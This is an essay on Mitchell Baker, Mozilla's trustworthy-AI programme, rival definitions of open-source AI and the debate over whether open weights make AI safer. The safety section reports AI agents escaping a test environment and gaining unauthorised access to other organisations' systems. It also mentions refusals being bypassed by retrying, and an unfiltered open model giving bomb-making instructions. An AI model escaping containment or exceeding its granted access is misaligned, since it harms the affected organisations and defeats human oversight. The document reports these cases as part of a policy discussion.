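# Mitchell Baker on Open-Source AI and Mozilla's Trustworthy-AI Programme

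## Mitchell Baker and Mozilla's trustworthy-AI programme

Mitchell Baker is an American lawyer and technology executive who co-founded Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, and led it in various roles until 2025. In her last years there she took up artificial intelligence. She argues that AI needs open alternatives that outsiders can inspect, run and change, because secrecy makes technology less safe and leaves power with the few companies that can afford to build it. Mozilla already had a "trustworthy AI" programme when she took up the subject, and its main documents were written mostly by other people.

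Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, hired Baker as a lawyer in 1994, and she was one of the first people in its legal department. When Netscape published its browser's source code in 1998, she wrote the licence for it, the Mozilla Public License. It lets anyone use and alter the code, even inside a commercial product, so long as they publish their changes to the files it covers. Version 2.0 dates from 2012, and event pages sometimes confuse it with the original. America Online, which had bought Netscape, laid her off in 2001, but she kept running the Mozilla project as a volunteer. She became president of the Mozilla Foundation when it started in 2003 and later its chair, and in 2007 she wrote the Mozilla Manifesto, a statement of principles for the internet. She was chief executive of the company that makes Firefox from 2005 to 2008 and again from 2020 to February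 2024.

Mozilla Corporation's income comes mainly from search deals, chiefly with Google. In Baker's time, Mozilla's *Foundation* page listed the company as a wholly owned subsidiary of the non-profit Mozilla Foundation. Mozilla has since grown to include an email company, a venture fund, an AI company and a data marketplace. In June 2026 a new non-profit called Mozilla.org took over the companies and the trademarks. It sits under the Foundation, which appoints most of its board. Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we* compares Mozilla.org to an endowment that divides money among the parts. The companies therefore have to serve a charitable mission while still supporting themselves financially, and this tension has affected the AI company more than most.

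Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and the training data. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders send it requests through a paid or free service. "Open source" is a stricter label with a disputed meaning, though people often use it loosely for open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also uses it this way, counting a model as open if its weights are downloadable, unless otherwise specified.

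### The 2020 plan

Mozilla Foundation staff recommended AI to the board as a focus in November 2018, under the name "better machine decision making", according to Mozilla's wiki. A year of interviews, reading and pilot campaigns followed. The Foundation published a draft paper, *Creating Trustworthy AI*, in May 2020 and a final version later that year. Mozilla's launch post described the paper as "more like an action plan" than a piece of research. The Foundation was spending more than $20 million a year on what it calls movement building (grants, fellowships, campaigns, festivals), and it directed that budget toward trustworthy AI.

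The term "trustworthy AI" came from an expert group advising the European Union. Mozilla Foundation defined it as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and that considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. Agency means, roughly, that people control what a product does to them and with their data. Accountability means that companies are held responsible when their systems discriminate, abuse data or endanger people. *Introduction to the Theory of Change* treats the two as complementary, with products designed to give people agency and companies held accountable when the design fails. The plan covered only consumer technology: social media, search, smart speakers, and lending and hiring platforms. It left the fight against police facial recognition and autonomous weapons to other organisations.

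Mozilla Foundation's *Executive Summary* sets out four areas where things had to change:

- **Industry norms.** People who build AI should learn to question what they build, and a wider range of people should take part. Mozilla was already backing ethics courses with computer science professors at 17 US universities.
- **Technology and products.** Developers should create new building blocks, and investors should support business models that don't rest on hoarding personal data. Mozilla promised to fund data trusts and data co-operatives, in which people govern their data collectively.
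- **Consumer demand.** The public should learn to tell good products from bad and put pressure on companies. Mozilla's contribution was its *Privacy Not Included* buyer's guide and its campaigns against particular firms.
- **Regulation and incentives.** Governments should enforce existing law, such as Europe's data-protection rules, and write new law where that falls short.

Mozilla pursues all four at once because of how it remembers the browser war. The Foundation credits four changes, none of which would have been enough alone: regulators reined in Microsoft, open-source developers made Firefox, web developers adopted common standards, and users switched.

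The plan is sensible, but its progress is hard to measure. Each of its four areas has four signs of progress, and none of the sixteen includes a number or a date. One is that "transparency is a feature of many AI-powered products and services", which could be true or false in almost any year depending on what counts as "many".

Mozilla's 2020 definition of trustworthy AI does not mention openness, the idea most closely tied to Baker's name. The executive summary mentions open source only once, to describe Mozilla's own speech tools. A closed product with strong privacy and an honest complaints process could therefore meet the definition.

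### The turn to open source

That changed in February 2024, when Mozilla published a progress report, *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, marked "Version 0.9", and asked for comments. Mark Surman, then president of the Mozilla Foundation, wrote it with Bdeir and colleagues. Baker is not named as an author or contributor, although she was chief executive of the Corporation until that month. The table lists some of the progress and gaps reported in each area.

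| Area | What had moved by February 2024 | What had not |
|---|---|---|
| Industry norms | 33 institutions had received $2.7 million from Mozilla for teaching responsible computing | Google and Meta had cut diversity spending; guidelines for responsible AI were still in flux |
| Technology and products | Hundreds of open models had appeared, along with tools for auditing AI | Open models were harder to use, and training costs shut out small teams |
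| Consumer awareness | After Mozilla campaigns, Slack added a blocking feature and YouTube announced data access for researchers | No wave of mainstream products offered people a real choice |
| Regulation | EU lawmakers had agreed on the AI Act in principle; the US president had issued an executive order | The US had no comprehensive privacy law, and the technology was outrunning the rules |

Much of what the middle column lists would have happened without Mozilla. Surman and colleagues also count the AI clauses that Hollywood writers and actors won by striking in 2023, which is fair in a survey of the field, but those clauses are weak evidence of the programme's influence. The Slack and YouTube changes are better evidence because each company did something specific that Mozilla had campaigned for, though neither change involved generative AI.

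Surman and colleagues wrote that since 2020 they had "come to believe" that open source and broad market access are key ingredients of agency and accountability. Their reason was that leading AI companies had since stopped publishing their research and begun selling access to closed models, while the large cloud companies had bought stakes in the most promising newcomers. Outside researchers can't audit models they can't access, and a small company can't build a more careful product if its rivals own all the parts. Mozilla had already argued in an October 2023 joint statement, with more than 1,800 signatories, that openness makes AI safer.

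Mozilla's definition of trustworthy AI barely changed. It now described technology "built and deployed in ways that support accountability and agency" and that advances well-being, and it still did not include openness. In 2024 Mozilla added the claim that open source is how you get to trustworthy AI, which could turn out to be wrong. Surman and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that open source does not inherently lead to trustworthy AI and that corporations can capture it. They also give an example that is awkward for the claim. The French company Mistral released an open model without content filters in September 2023, and researchers soon got bomb-making instructions out of it. Mistral's founder answered that safety was the responsibility of the people who build applications on the model. Surman and colleagues reply that bad actors can abuse closed models as well, which is true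 but doesn't settle which kind is worse.

Baker's own version has fewer qualifications. In *For the sake of our digital future, open source must win*, which she wrote as executive chair near the end of 2024, she called today's AI systems black boxes and compared the industry with the software business of the 1990s, when a few companies controlled the market. Closed systems built on secrecy had not made people safer online, she wrote, and AI was "no different — in fact it's less trustworthy with greater consequences". She pointed readers to the February report for Mozilla's account of its progress so far, and wanted Mozilla to "do more and do it faster".

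### What Mozilla paid for

Baker was chief executive when Mozilla committed large sums to a venture fund and an AI laboratory. Mozilla (2025) traces both to the first phase of a growth strategy that it began to develop in mid-2021. The fund, Mozilla Ventures, started in November 2022 with $35 million for young companies working on privacy, decentralisation or trustworthy AI. The laboratory, Mozilla.ai, followed in March 2023 with $30 million. Mozilla (2024) lists both first among its AI milestones.

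These sums are small for the industry they were meant to change. Surman and colleagues put the price of one specialised AI chip at up to $30,000 and wrote that training a model like GPT-4 takes thousands of them. At that price, all of Mozilla.ai's funding would have bought a thousand chips, leaving nothing for electricity or staff, so it could not have afforded to train a rival to the leading closed models. Mozilla Ventures invested slowly. By February 2024 it had put $4 million into trustworthy-AI startups, about a ninth of the fund, though venture funds normally spread their spending over years. Its investments included Fiddler, which makes tools for explaining what a model is doing, and Lelapa AI, a South African firm that builds tools for African languages.

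Two projects better show what Mozilla can do at its size. Common Voice is a public collection of speech recordings, donated by volunteers, for training speech-recognition software. By early 2024 it had data sets in more than 100 languages, many of which the big technology companies don't support. It is older than the 2020 paper and probably has the strongest claim of any part of the programme to have made something the market would not have.

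The other, llamafile, dates from late 2023. It packs a model's weights and the software needed to run them into a single file that works on an ordinary laptop without installation or an internet connection, so users' prompts stay on the machine. This gives users agency in the 2020 sense, and here that agency does depend on openness, because the weights can be packaged only if their owner releases them. It also depends on someone else having paid to train the model.

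### Mozilla.ai, from laboratory to software company

In the founding pitch for Mozilla.ai, Surman and Draief (2023, *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*) imagined AI that would deal with shops, social networks and government offices on a person's behalf. Each person would own their AI, and trusted third parties would run it. (Moez Draief, a computer scientist, was the company's first managing director.) The practical plan was an open-source kit that would let any developer add AI that was "trustworthy by default", beginning with a "trust layer" on top of large language models. One early project looked for ways to tell when a model was making things up. By February 2024 the company had shifted its emphasis to small, specialised models that experts in a subject could adapt.

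Mozilla.ai changed course in March 2025, when John Dickerson, a former computer science professor who had co-founded an AI monitoring firm, became chief executive with orders to find revenue. In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025), he described the original company as "more of a pure R&D lab". The Foundation's $30 million was still the company's only funding that August, and he planned to look for outside investors in early 2026. He also planned a commercial product that would use the company's open-source components but would not itself be open source.

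Mozilla.ai now has two main products. Octonous, its "flagship SaaS product" according to *Join Mozilla.ai*, is an assistant for office work. A user describes a task in plain language, and Octonous carries it out across email, documents and other connected apps, asking for approval before it sends or changes anything. Otari is a gateway for engineers, a layer of software between a company's programs and the AI models they call. It tracks spending, enforces budgets and lets the company switch models. Otari is open source, and Mozilla.ai also offers a hosted version that bills by the amount of text processed.

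Otari, Mozilla.ai's gateway, fits the mission fairly well. Developers who leave a closed provider for an open-weight model usually lose tools such as web search and a safe place to run code. Mozilla.ai explained in its launch post, *Otari*, that the gateway supplies those tools to any model that can use them. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters*, a strategy from January 2026, almost a year after Baker left, provides the reasoning behind this approach. It argues that closed systems are winning because they are easier to use, so open ones have to become just as easy.

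Octonous, Mozilla.ai's flagship, is a stranger fit for a company founded to build an open alternative. According to the 2026 announcement, *Octonous Open Beta*, users can choose models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, or bring their own. Most people who just sign up will therefore have their work sent to one of the big closed providers. The approval step is a decent design, and being able to switch provider has some value. But these features serve the 2020 goals of control and choice, and a company with no interest in open source could offer them too.

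There is little public evidence of how widely Mozilla.ai's products are used. *Building in the Open at Mozilla.ai*, the company's review of 2025, lists conferences, podcasts, several new open-source tools and about ten published templates, but gives no figures for users or revenue. The Octonous announcement describes a small group of early testers and workshops in Lisbon and Berlin, also without numbers. AI Engineer's *Mozilla.ai*, a conference profile from August 2026, describes the company as still "working toward product-market fit", meaning that it has yet to find enough customers who want its products. This doesn't mean the products are bad, but Mozilla.ai can't yet serve as proof that open AI can cover its costs.

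### Baker's last year at Mozilla

Baker stepped down as chief executive on 8 February 2024 to focus on AI and internet safety as executive chair. She told Brady (2024), in *Mozilla names new CEO as it doubles down on data privacy*, that the decision was her own and that the state of the internet and public trust made it urgent. For her, success would mean influencing the conversation and giving consumers and developers a meaningful choice.

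Her record as chief executive matters here because the case for Mozilla's AI work leans on Firefox, the open product that broke a monopoly, and Firefox had been losing market share for years. Brady put its share of the browser market at more than 30 per cent at its height and in low single digits by 2024. A sceptic can reasonably ask why an organisation that couldn't hold on to its browser users should expect to win over AI users, and whether the $65 million for a fund and a laboratory would have been better spent on Firefox. Mozilla says it has to do both. Firefox "remains the core of what we do", it wrote in February 2025, but Mozilla's survival also depends on new sources of income, and open-source AI is part of how it means to stay relevant. That is a reasonable answer to the question about money, but whether Mozilla can win over AI users is still open, and Mozilla.ai's results so far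 don't help answer it.

The programme also lost people while Baker was chair. Del Valle (2024) reported in *Mozilla is eliminating its advocacy division* that the Mozilla Foundation laid off 30 per cent of its staff in late October 2024 and closed its advocacy and global programmes divisions. Two of the four areas in the 2020 plan, consumer demand and regulation, relied heavily on advocacy. According to the Romanian site itmania.ro, Brandon Borrman, Mozilla's vice-president for communications, said the Foundation was ending some work it had historically supported to gain clarity and focus.

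By the end of 2024 Baker was on sabbatical and expected to remain so for part of 2025. She did not return as chair. On 19 February 2025 Mozilla named new chairs for its boards and announced that she was leaving the boards of both the Foundation and the Corporation. It thanked her warmly but gave no reason for her departure. She had been a chair devoted to AI for about a year, including some time on leave, which helps to explain why so much of what Mozilla has published on AI appears under other people's names. She has since held a fellowship at the AI and Society Institute in Paris.

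## What counts as open AI

The licence largely determines whether ordinary software is open source. Anyone with a program's source code and legal permission to change it can rebuild the program or turn it into a different one. AI models have no single equivalent of source code, and nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads a program. A company can therefore release its weights under a very permissive licence and still withhold everything that would explain how it made them.

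*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights, any of which can have documentation, licences and safeguards attached. People can use the weights to adapt the model by training it a little further (fine-tuning). They can use the training code to see how the developer filtered the data and to repeat the process on their own data. Researchers can search the data for bias, or for hate speech the model learned from. Good documentation explains what outsiders would otherwise have to guess.

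Access to the data matters most when something has gone wrong with it. If a developer trained a model on fraudulent material, or on personal data whose owners have withdrawn consent, the developer can't easily remove that data from the weights. The model has to be retrained without it, and outsiders can do that only if they have the code and the rest of the data. They also need a lot of computing power, which a licence does not provide.

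### Rival standards

On the strictest view, a model is open source only if its developer releases all the training data. Without the data, nobody can reproduce the model, so nobody can fully check it. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports that critics take this view. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which decides what counts as a digital public good, also requires the release of all training data. A few developers already work this way. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its Pythia models with 154 training snapshots of each and tools to reconstruct the order of the training data.

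The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, chose a less strict rule in its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024. Developers must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and must publish the weights and the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model. They can keep the training data private, but must supply "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". This includes where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where to get any of it that is public or for sale.

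The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says developers must share any data they can legally pass on, while the Definition itself requires only a description of the data and a list of its sources.

The Initiative's best argument for not requiring developers to release their training data comes from medicine. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, but it can describe them well enough for another hospital to build a matching dataset. Laws that let a developer train on data often forbid sharing it, so requiring full release would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. This argument is convincing for hospitals, but less so for a general chatbot trained on web pages, whose developer may fear lawsuits or want to keep an edge over rivals.

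The Open Source Initiative also arrived at the rule in a slightly odd way. Volunteers voted on which parts people need in order to study and change a model, and training data landed in a group labelled "maybe required". In its account of the process, the Initiative admits that it arbitrarily set the cutoff just above that group, to see whether a definition that didn't require the data would let in systems that were plainly not open. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral still failed, and Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the US, still qualified. Those results are reassuring, but the Initiative in effect chose a principle by checking that it gave the expected answers.

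White and colleagues' (2024) Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation backs, sorts models into three classes rather than setting a single threshold. It lists fifteen components, and each one a developer releases needs a suitable open licence. Class III, "Open Model", covers the minimum for using a model. Class II, "Open Tooling", requires more of the components, and Class I, "Open Science", requires all of them, including data. *Defining Open Source AI*, from the AI Alliance, an industry coalition, gives a looser working definition. Under it, a permissive licence and technical documentation are roughly enough, and both Llama and DeepSeek-R1 count.

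### Llama, DeepSeek and Apertus

A real model can count as open under one of these standards but not another. The table compares Meta's Llama family, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model from January 2025, and Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in September 2025.

| | Llama | DeepSeek-R1 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Downloadable | Downloadable | Downloadable, with snapshots from many stages of training |
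| Training data | Key details secret | Secret | Public, including the fine-tuning data |
| Training code | Key details secret | Too little to repeat the training | Public |
| Documentation | Vague about the data | Detailed on the model's design, nothing usable on the data | Thorough, though without a peer-reviewed paper at release |
| Licence | Meta's own | MIT, a standard open-source licence | Apache 2.0, also standard |
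| Open Source AI Definition | Fails | Fails | Very probably passes |
| Model Openness Framework | Probably no class, because of the licence | Class III | Probably Class I or close to it |

The DeepSeek column draws mainly on Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who examined the model for the European Open Source AI Index, a database that grades models on fourteen criteria. They suspect that DeepSeek's carefully chosen dataset is its main advantage over competitors, which would explain why it describes its methods so freely and its data hardly at all. They also reported a custom licence on the weights, whereas OpenUK's *AI Action Summit AI Openness Report* gives the MIT licence. The disagreement changes little, because R1 fails the Definition on data and code under either licence. The Class III rating comes from a newsletter, Why Try AI's *Just How Open Is "Open-Source" AI?*

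The European Open Source AI Index links to Apertus's datasets and to lists of web domains that block crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes a newer version that the Swiss team has since released.

Meta and DeepSeek are both guilty of openwashing (calling a system open while withholding what openness should provide) by the Definition's standard, but not by the AI Alliance's. Llama lacks components the Definition requires, and the Open Source Initiative also objected to Llama 2's licence in 2023. DeepSeek falls short almost entirely because of missing components, so someone who checked only licences would catch Llama and miss DeepSeek. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry an approved open-source licence, but adds that this doesn't mean they meet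 the Definition. Meta rejected the Definition as soon as it came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024).

### Describing openness without ruling on it

In February 2024, before the Definition was finished, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people from start-ups, non-profit laboratories and civil society to discuss what "open" should mean in AI. Basdevant and colleagues wrote up this Columbia Convening that May. They proposed describing the openness of each part of the model and of the system around it, such as the user interface, moderation filters and hardware. They wanted separate names for different kinds of openness, such as open weights and open data, and a clearer account of the benefits and risks of opening each part. They also argued that nobody can judge safety from the model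 alone, because it depends heavily on how people deploy the model.

"Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models" (2024) deliberately omits a list of requirements for open AI. Its co-authors included Yann LeCun of Meta and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, whose organisations disagreed over the Open Source AI Definition that October, so a shared vocabulary was probably the most the group could have agreed on. Baker was not a co-author.

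Mark Surman presented an updated version in August 2026, in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026), after the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* had published it as an article. The approach is less new than the title suggests, because the 2024 paper already said that openness is a gradient, that safety depends on the whole system, and that no single level of openness is correct, which are the ideas Surman highlights. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026) usefully adds governance to the things that can be more or less open. The article also appeared during an active policy debate, in which regulators benefit from being able to specify "weights and training code" instead of just "open".

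But a public funder can't decide which projects to pay for from a vocabulary alone. Someone still has to set a criterion for what counts as open, and Baker has proposed one.

### Baker on licences and data

Baker had been through a similar argument over software licences. In February 2025, weeks before she left Mozilla's boards, she gave a keynote at FOSDEM, a free-software conference in Brussels. She recalled the years when supporters of the Apache licence and supporters of the GNU General Public License each insisted on their own licence. The terms clashed, so developers couldn't combine Apache code with Mozilla code.

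Baker's own licence, the early Mozilla Public License, was part of the problem. It had a strong clause protecting copyright, which no other project had, as well as one on patents. She had wanted the copyright clause because individual programmers rarely hold patents but usually own the copyright in what they write, so it gave them some power. She eventually decided that working with everyone else's code mattered more, and told the audience that the choice had been painful.

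Baker expected AI to need the same kind of compromise, and Mozilla had endorsed the Initiative's definition with the data problem in mind. An audience member asked how anyone could call a model open without knowing what was inside it. Speaking for herself and not for Mozilla, Baker said she hoped the lenient data requirement would become stricter over time. She suggested reproducibility as a practical test and noted that reproducing a model requires the data.

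Baker would like a standard close to the strict one, but accepts the lenient one for now for the sake of unity. Comparing this with her licence compromise makes the Definition look a little better than it is. Users of Mozilla's software still had all of its source code after she gave up the copyright clause, whereas users of a model whose training data is withheld lack something they need to rebuild it. Baker also said in the keynote that DeepSeek looked pretty open, pointing to its MIT licence, but a look at the components doesn't support that judgement.

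### Six layers

By July 2026 Baker no longer thought it worth waiting for a settled definition. Baker (2026), in *Europe and Open Source AI*, advises the European Union to start building, because she expects agreement to come only once enough people have practical experience. She treats the licence as the first of six layers:

1. Licence terms decide whether something is open source at all.
2. Technology covers what to build, what to adopt from others, and where products from different makers have to work together.
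3. The team consists of people who will often accept lower pay because they believe in the mission. Baker wants fellowships for them, and ways to contribute alongside a day job.
4. Collaborative development and governance mean that contributors decide for the good of the whole project, even when their employers would prefer something else.
5. Products are what people choose to use. Engineers liked Mozilla's first one, the Mozilla Application Suite, but consumers found it unfriendly. Firefox used the same technology and put the user first.
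6. Organisations take legal responsibility for the work and protect it through sales and restructurings.

Baker's example for the technology layer is tabbed browsing. A volunteer wrote it for Firefox without asking anyone at Mozilla, people liked it, and it became standard. She sees the same thing in how quickly hobbyists got Meta's first Llama model running on smaller and smaller devices after it became widely available in 2023. The Llama case is a good argument for leaving room for unplanned work, but it complicates the case for strict definitions, because Llama fell far short of the Open Source Initiative's standard and the weights were enough for this kind of tinkering.

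The example for the organisational layer is MySQL, a database that a Scandinavian company gave away under an open-source licence while selling it to businesses on other terms. A larger company bought the business, and Oracle then bought that company. MySQL's founders distrusted Oracle's plans, so they used their right to copy the code and develop it separately (known as forking), and set up the MariaDB Foundation to maintain the new version. A separate company selling MariaDB products later struggled and ended up owned by a private equity firm, but the foundation kept the open project going.

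MySQL's founders needed the licence to leave and the foundation to survive afterwards, which supports Baker's view that a licence is necessary but not sufficient. They also had the complete source code and years of experience with it, whereas someone who forks DeepSeek-R1 gets the weights without the training data or a usable recipe. Baker also argues that the right to fork is worth less to people who had no part in the development. Her six layers are a practitioner's checklist, drawn largely from projects she knows, and nobody has tested whether they predict success in AI, but her point about forking applies well there.

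### The Definition as a condition for EU money

Baker's first recommendation is that every AI model project seeking EU public funding should at least meet the Open Source AI Definition. Projects that score higher on the Model Openness Framework, or meet the Digital Public Goods Alliance's standard, would get more money and computing time. This turns her hope at FOSDEM into an incentive, because the minimum stays lenient about data while the extra support encourages projects to release it. The tiers need some adjusting. DeepSeek-R1 reaches Class III of the framework but fails the Definition, so any bonus would have to start at Class II.

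Hardly any famous model would qualify under the Definition. In August 2026 Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information the Definition requires. However, the ten criteria Mozilla printed with the comparison come from the older definition for software, which doesn't cover training data. Some models do qualify, though most of them get less attention. Mozilla praises the Swiss one for releasing its weights, data and code.

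The Open Source Initiative lists five systems or model families that passed its 2024 trial: Pythia, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder, and Google's T5. It thought BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would pass if their legal terms changed. Apertus very probably belongs on the list of those that pass. Within the EU, the French model Lucie and the multi-country EuroLLM look like the best candidates. Both rank fairly high in the European Open Source AI Index, but its criteria differ from the Definition's, so a high rank doesn't prove that a model meets the Definition. Mistral Large 3, from Europe's best-known AI company, ranks far lower and would almost certainly fail.

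Baker's proposed rule would decide who gets public money, which Meta and DeepSeek can do without. Leaving out most of today's popular models would be a fatal flaw only if the rule decided which models Europeans may use. A project that hasn't begun training can record its data sources as it goes, which is far easier than reconstructing them later, and it can keep sensitive data private. Apertus shows that a public team can do considerably more than the rule's minimum. The rule is meant to exclude most of today's popular models, and this is reasonable because if taxpayers pay for a model, other taxpayer-funded teams should be able to learn how to make the next one.

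The rule would also clear up some confusion about what EU-funded projects must publish. According to Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026), these projects already have to publish open-source models, but people agree only that this includes the weights. Baker's minimum would add the code and the data information.

Open Future found that public teams routinely rely on a part of EU copyright law that lets rights holders opt out, because anyone may use the teams' models commercially. The teams must spend scarce money and computing time handling opt-outs, which have no standard format, or risk liability. Fully describing the training data also makes it easier for rights holders to sue. Baker accepts that disclosure has led to lawsuits, but argues that secrecy leaves the harm in place and rewards those who hide it. She is right, but a small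 public laboratory would still face legal bills that a secretive competitor avoids, unless the EU adopts the rules she suggests to favour documented data.

Someone would also have to check compliance. The Initiative approves licences but doesn't certify individual systems. In its 2024 trial, most volunteers couldn't finish their reviews because they couldn't find the documents. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* called for a compliance process that covers the systems themselves. Baker wants an EU body to publish criteria for systems that claim the AI Act's open-source exemptions, but she doesn't say who would judge whether a grant applicant's data description is detailed enough. A funder has an advantage over the volunteers because it can refuse to pay until it receives the documents.

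Fine-tuning is the harder problem, and it is how small teams usually get a good model cheaply. Under the Definition, a model has to come with the data information and code behind its weights, and a team that starts from someone else's weights can't supply what the original developer kept secret. Fietje, a Dutch model built on Microsoft's Phi-2, would fail because Phi-2 does, however open its maker is about his own work. The hobbyists who shrank Llama, whom Baker holds up as an example, couldn't have got a grant for it either. The EU could fix this by applying the full Definition to projects that train from scratch and asking fine-tuning projects to document only what they add, though it would then fund some models whose origins nobody outside the original company can inspect.

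## Does openness make AI safer?

Baker's funding rule is based on the assumption that people learn more from models they can inspect. She and Mozilla also claim, more boldly, that openness makes AI safer. Mozilla made this argument to governments in autumn 2023, as world leaders gathered in Britain for the AI Safety Summit. A week later, in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), Mark Surman and a co-author complained that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose rules that would shut down open-source AI.

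### The joint statement

Baker signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Some of the other signatories worked for firms that gain from open models, including three from Mistral, two from Meta and two from Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Mozilla's venture fund has backed the companies of at least two more. But the list also includes the journalist Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, who had no obvious product to sell.

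The signatories acknowledged having "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". Someone could therefore sign and still oppose publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, so the long list of signatories is weak evidence that experts agreed about publishing weights.

The "Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness" acknowledges that people can abuse open models and that careless developers can deploy them badly, but says the same is true of proprietary technology. It argues from experience that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous", and concludes that openness is essential to safety. It says it is naive to think that tight proprietary control is the only protection against harm to society at large. It also warns about regulation and concentrated power. The point about proprietary control is true, but a particular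 model may still be too dangerous to publish.

The argument also uses "openness" in more than one sense. Scrutiny requires information, such as test results, incident reports and descriptions of training data, as well as access for outside researchers. A company can provide all of this while keeping its weights private. It can also publish weights but not training data, as DeepSeek did with R1. The signatories wanted more independent research, better monitoring tools for regulators and lower barriers for new companies. Downloadable weights help new companies and some research, but regulators can monitor a system without its weights being public. Evidence that scrutiny works therefore mostly supports publishing information, while most of the safety debate is about publishing weights.

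### "Secret is safer"

Baker gives a fuller version in her 2026 paper, where she uses "secret is safer" to describe the argument that hiding how a technology works protects the public. She grants that secrecy is safer for the company that owns the technology, which can hide its mistakes and tune the product for its own benefit. But regulators struggle to tell whether the company is complying with the law, and everyone else has to trust the brand.

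Baker's main evidence is Firefox. In Mozilla's early days, people kept asking whether developing a browser in public made it less secure. Mozilla kept its bug process open, took help from volunteers around the world, and ran a bug bounty, which pays people who find and report flaws. She says Firefox set the security standard for browsers and then raised it. She also saw the internal security practices of some of the biggest software companies of the time, and says they put convenience and profit well ahead of their customers' safety. Baker is a good witness, but she names no companies and gives no figures. Readers have to trust her account, which slightly weakens her argument against taking security on trust.

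Recent events support Baker's position on closed models. In *Open it up*, Artifacts described two incidents disclosed in 2026: an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the infrastructure of three organisations. Outsiders could not have predicted either incident. But a duty to report incidents would address much of this problem without anyone publishing weights.

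Baker's most recent example is Britain's National Health Service. In April 2026, Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute that simulates an attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. Anthropic gave a limited set of organisations access to the model for defensive work, and some of the flaws they found were in NHS England's software. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) reports that in early May NHS England ordered staff to remove several hundred code repositories from public view. Counts of how many it actually closed range from nearly 200 to more than 850.

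On 14 May the Government Digital Service and its parent department published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which tells departments to keep code open by default. They reason that most of the danger comes from weaknesses in running systems and from slow repairs. Publishing code doesn't create these weaknesses, and attackers can often find them without seeing the code. Closing a repository that was already public may achieve little because others may have copied it, and independent researchers had already archived the NHS code. According to the guidance, published code can still modestly speed up an attacker's work, perhaps more so with AI. A department can close code if it explains who the attacker is, what the attacker would gain from publication and how harm would follow.

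Baker concludes that institutions willing to examine the claim that "secret is safer" can reach the opposite conclusion. That's fair, although the institution that examined the claim wasn't the one that closed the code. The guidance is persuasive about source code, partly because it requires every public repository to have a named owner, a way for outsiders to report flaws, and deadlines for fixing serious ones. Openness is safe under those conditions because somebody can repair the flaws that other people find.

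### Weights are harder to patch

When an outsider finds and reports a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla fixes it and users install the update. Most of these steps work badly for an open-weight model. Weights aren't readable like code, so outsiders mostly have to look for faults by testing how the model behaves. The developer can train a better version but can't make anyone who downloaded the old one switch.

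AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, explains that a company running a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards as people find ways round them, and withdraw the model. If it releases the weights, it permanently loses these options. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. AISI's testers didn't need to do so when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of its hacking tasks, because the model complied after they tried again a few times.

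A deeper problem with the comparison is that a browser flaw is a mistake that everyone except an attacker wants fixed, while a model's skill at breaking into networks is an ability that defenders want too. Public inspection will not remove that ability. Scrutiny can protect a model's users from bias, hidden faults and privacy leaks, but it does much less for the people a user decides to attack. Firefox never posed this danger to others on anything like the same scale, so we can't learn much about it from Firefox's record.

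Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a similar objection before Congress in 2023, about three months before the joint statement. He said advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path" because nobody can monitor abuse or revoke access once the weights are public. He and AISI were objecting to the general position that releasing powerful weights is safe, not replying to the joint statement.

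AISI also lists benefits of open-weight models: organisations can run them privately, adapt them, and rely on them not to change, and some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to weights. This partly supports Baker, but it doesn't settle whether the benefits outweigh the risk for a model that is very good at hacking.

### Three replies

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, responds directly to Amodei in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). He points out that a company's power to revoke access comes from its contract with customers, and argues that the people Amodei fears were never customers. Most of the companies releasing the strongest open weights are beyond the US government's reach. Two million open models are already on Hugging Face, and many of them run on a laptop.

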